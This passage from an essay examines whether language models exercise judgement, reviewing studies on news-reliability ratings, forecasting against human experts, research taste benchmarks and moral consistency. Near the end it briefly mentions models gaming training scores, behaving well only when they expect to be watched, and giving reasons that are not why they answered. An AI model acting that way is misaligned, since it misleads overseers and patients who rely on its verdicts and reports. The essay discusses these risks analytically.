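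The models rejected between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates as unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites: GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% of them and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models made this mistake most often with right-leaning sites. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, which would make this a fault of the data.

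One version of the test gave models only the site's web address. Gemini's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification, was 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, so it evidently relied heavily on prior knowledge of the sites. But people also use prior knowledge when they recognise a newspaper's name, and it would be odd to ignore it.

The models also listed keywords to explain their ratings, such as "transparency" for reliable sites and "conspiracy" for unreliable ones. Loru and colleagues take these as indirect evidence that models may judge by associations between words. This evidence is weak because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Public statements of the claim are less cautious. One of the researchers writes in Scientific American, "Where a human judges, a model correlates," and Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in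 Large Language Models* states that models rely on word associations and not on critical reasoning.

A smaller experiment compared a model with people directly. Fifty non-experts and a group of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure to judge the reliability of 27 Italian news sites. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The agents identified every site that NewsGuard rated unreliable but also rejected many that it rated reliable. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's ratings.

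The people and the agents both nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The agents usually put openness about ownership among their top three criteria. The people rarely chose it and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. Loru and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers also look into who is behind a site. They nevertheless suggest that the people's concern for accuracy probably came from deliberate reasoning and the model's came from patterns in its training text.

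The experiment shows that the two groups used different criteria and that the model's were closer to the experts'. It measured neither process. It also can't show that the training objective causes the difference, because nobody varied the objective and all of these models had been through post-training.

### People with institutions, models without

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept that people may mistake fluent text for knowledge, and that a model has no experience of life and takes no responsibility. They object that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has a body, colleagues, a history and institutions with a model described largely without the search tools, users and organisations that surround it in practice.

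Human judgement gets much of its reliability from such surroundings. On their own, people often mistake correlation for cause, express too much confidence and find reasons for what they already wanted to believe. Written records, second opinions and repeated experiments catch many of these errors. Cabitza and Colombo point out that a telescope doesn't perceive anything, but astronomers can still gain knowledge with it because they have ways of checking the results.

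They compare two clinicians who use the same model. One just asks it a question. The other uses a system that finds the relevant passages in an accredited guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires the clinician to verify and sign every claim before it enters the patient's record. The second is much more trustworthy.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues recommend human review when the stakes are high, but they regard search tools and similar additions as partial remedies that can make a model more persuasive without giving it beliefs. Even if that is true of the model, the clinician's final verdict may still be better. Cabitza and Colombo's reply is also limited, because they claim only that a practice that includes the model can produce sound judgement, not that the model itself judges. To find out what the model contributes, researchers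 have to give people and models the same task and comparable access to information.

### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments come close to such a test, and later events settle who was right. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where 0 means that the teams did equally well:

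| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---:|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last difference is far too small to tell the teams apart (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result holds only for the best systems.

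Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

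However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a human result from two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges the problem. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, where both teams forecast in the same season.

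The institute values the prediction-market questions that make up half of ForecastBench because they often require judgement about one-off events. But forecasters see the market's current price, which is already a good forecast, and can copy it. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, tested the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August and found that none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the price. A tie on these questions may therefore show only that neither side could improve on the market.

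A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still add information that market prices don't reflect. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than market prices on one set of questions, but combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. For example, if the best available estimate is 70%, the market price implies 60% and the system forecasts 82%, their average of 71% is closer to the best estimate than either.

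The forecaster Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He withdrew that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though by then he was working with an AI forecasting company. Alexander, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), thinks that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that this success may not carry over to other kinds, such as conditional questions about how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

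For this kind of judgement, calling the verdict a prediction is not a criticism. Forecasting tournaments reward forecasters using proper scoring rules, a family that includes the next-token loss, and a developer can use such a score as a training reward. A single number therefore measures most of what people want from a forecaster.

### Choosing experiments and questions

Researchers use "taste" to mean judgement about which problems are worth solving and which experiments would solve them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures judgement about experiments. Each model proposed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research and drew conclusions from the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments so that the models' programming skill did not affect the comparison.

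Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt on each was the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in the computing time it needed to reach the same scores, so a result that took the expert 40 hours on a graphics processor would take the model about 17. With so few problems and experts, the efficiency estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

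By this measure, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. Models have apparently become much quicker at reaching a good result, but their ability to find better ones has not improved as fast.

TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it can't show whether a model would choose a good one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' research questions and study designs with those in a leading political scientist's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) had six models read the research literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched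 the broad directions of the published work but matched its specific approaches far less well.

A model's research proposal may be better than anything the field tried, so failing to match what researchers did next isn't always bad judgement. A developer could train a model to predict which papers researchers will publish or cite, but the model would learn the field's fashions along with its standards. The choice of objective matters a good deal here, because nobody has a score for a question's importance that is as trustworthy as an election result.

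### Assessing quality

Experts often disagree about quality, which makes it hard to test models' judgement. In August 2026 Anthropic released TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and asked models which proposal in each pair was better. When the company first collected ratings, experienced researchers agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Having the researchers discuss their ratings and keeping only the confident ones raised agreement to 68%.

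The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the benchmark 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Random guessing would reach 60% on 92 pairs about one time in 30, so this is only slight evidence that the model shares the researchers' judgement. However, its score rose with the amount of reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared several models with people as judges of AI-written answers in global health. The study measured each model's severity by an odds ratio, which is 1 if the model is as likely as people to give a higher rating. GPT-5 was much harsher than people, at 0.33, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more lenient, at 5.81. Claude was closest to people, at 0.88, but the estimate was too uncertain to meet the study's standard for equivalence.

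All of these models began by learning to predict text, yet they erred in opposite directions. Their shared pretraining objective can't explain that difference, which more likely comes from their data or later training. A judge that is always equally harsh is also easy to correct by adjusting its scores, but disagreement about which answer is better is a more serious problem.

### Moral judgement

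No later event shows whether a moral judgement was right, so researchers mostly measure how closely models agree with people. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* cites research in which models' moral ratings closely followed those of English speakers, but matched those of people around the world less well. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* cites a study in which models stereotyped the moral values of non-Western populations and exaggerated concerns that are common in the West. A model trained mostly on English text would probably have this problem under any training objective.

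Agreement with people is also a weak test, because a model could report what most people think without weighing anything. Consistency is a stricter test, which requires that a moral verdict change only when something morally relevant changes. The answers about harassment and torture fail it, since torture is worse than harassment and anyone who accepts torture to prevent an apocalypse should also accept harassment to prevent one.

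Germani and Spitale (2025) ran a similar test in which they kept a text the same and changed its supposed source. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, including vaccine mandates and climate policy, and then rated them 192,000 times. The researchers either named no source or attributed the statement to another model or to a person of a particular nationality, which is rarely a good reason to change one's opinion of an argument. According to the University of Zurich, the ratings were biased only when the models were told who had supposedly written the text.

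People are inconsistent in similar ways. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% chose the safe programme when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. A model whose verdict changes with the wording therefore fails a test that many people also fail.

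The training objective matters here because the next-token loss doesn't penalise contradictions between contexts. A developer could discourage them by asking the model the same question in different words and rewarding matching answers. But this would improve only consistency, and consistent judgements can still be bigoted.

### If the verdicts were equally good

Even if a model's decisions about patients came to match the doctor's in every case, Smith would still say that the model doesn't care whether the patients recover. *The sophist in the server* makes a similar point about science. Although it accepts that current models reason in a limited but important sense, it argues that their reasoning lacks the commitments that normally anchor a scientist's. It compares the models with the ancient Greek sophists, who could argue equally well for either side.

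Caring about an outcome is a motive that affects what a person does. A doctor who cares will check a dangerous dose twice and may notice a symptom that nobody asked about. Training can encourage the same behaviour. The next-token loss treats a wrong dose like any other wrong token, but a reward can count it a thousand times as heavily as a spelling mistake. It is less clear that such a reward makes a model care. The model might check doses only in situations like those in its training, or only when it expects somebody to look, and the cheating described earlier shows that models can pursue a score in ways that defeat its purpose. A low loss or a high reward doesn't establish whether a model could feel anything about the patient, which is a question about consciousness.

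Whether someone suffers for a mistake depends on their position in the world. A doctor can lose her licence, her income and her friends' respect, but a model has none of these to lose. A penalty during training changes the model's parameters but takes nothing away from it, and changing the objective would not give it a position like the doctor's. The risk of loss makes people careful, but it can also distort their judgement. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order tests that the patient doesn't need, and courts don't let judges decide cases in which they have money at stake. So a good verdict doesn't always require a personal stake.

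Whether someone can answer for a judgement depends mainly on their social standing. *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* holds that the legitimacy of a clinical judgement depends on who makes it, the standards they use, and their commitment to accept responsibility for it. A medical student might diagnose every patient correctly and still lack the licence needed to sign a prescription, which more knowledge alone wouldn't supply. A model is in the same position, and at present the clinician who signs, or the organisation that uses the model, has to answer for the judgement.

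Answering for a verdict is partly an ability, however. The doctor must be able to explain why she operated, and to change her mind if her reasons turn out to be bad. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that a model can defend a judgement only by generating more plausible text. The training objective matters here, because rewarding only the final answer doesn't ensure that the written reasoning affected it. The model may then give a good argument for the operation that isn't the reason it recommended operating. People also invent reasons after the fact, but a hospital can question the doctor, compare her account with the records and suspend her if they don't match.
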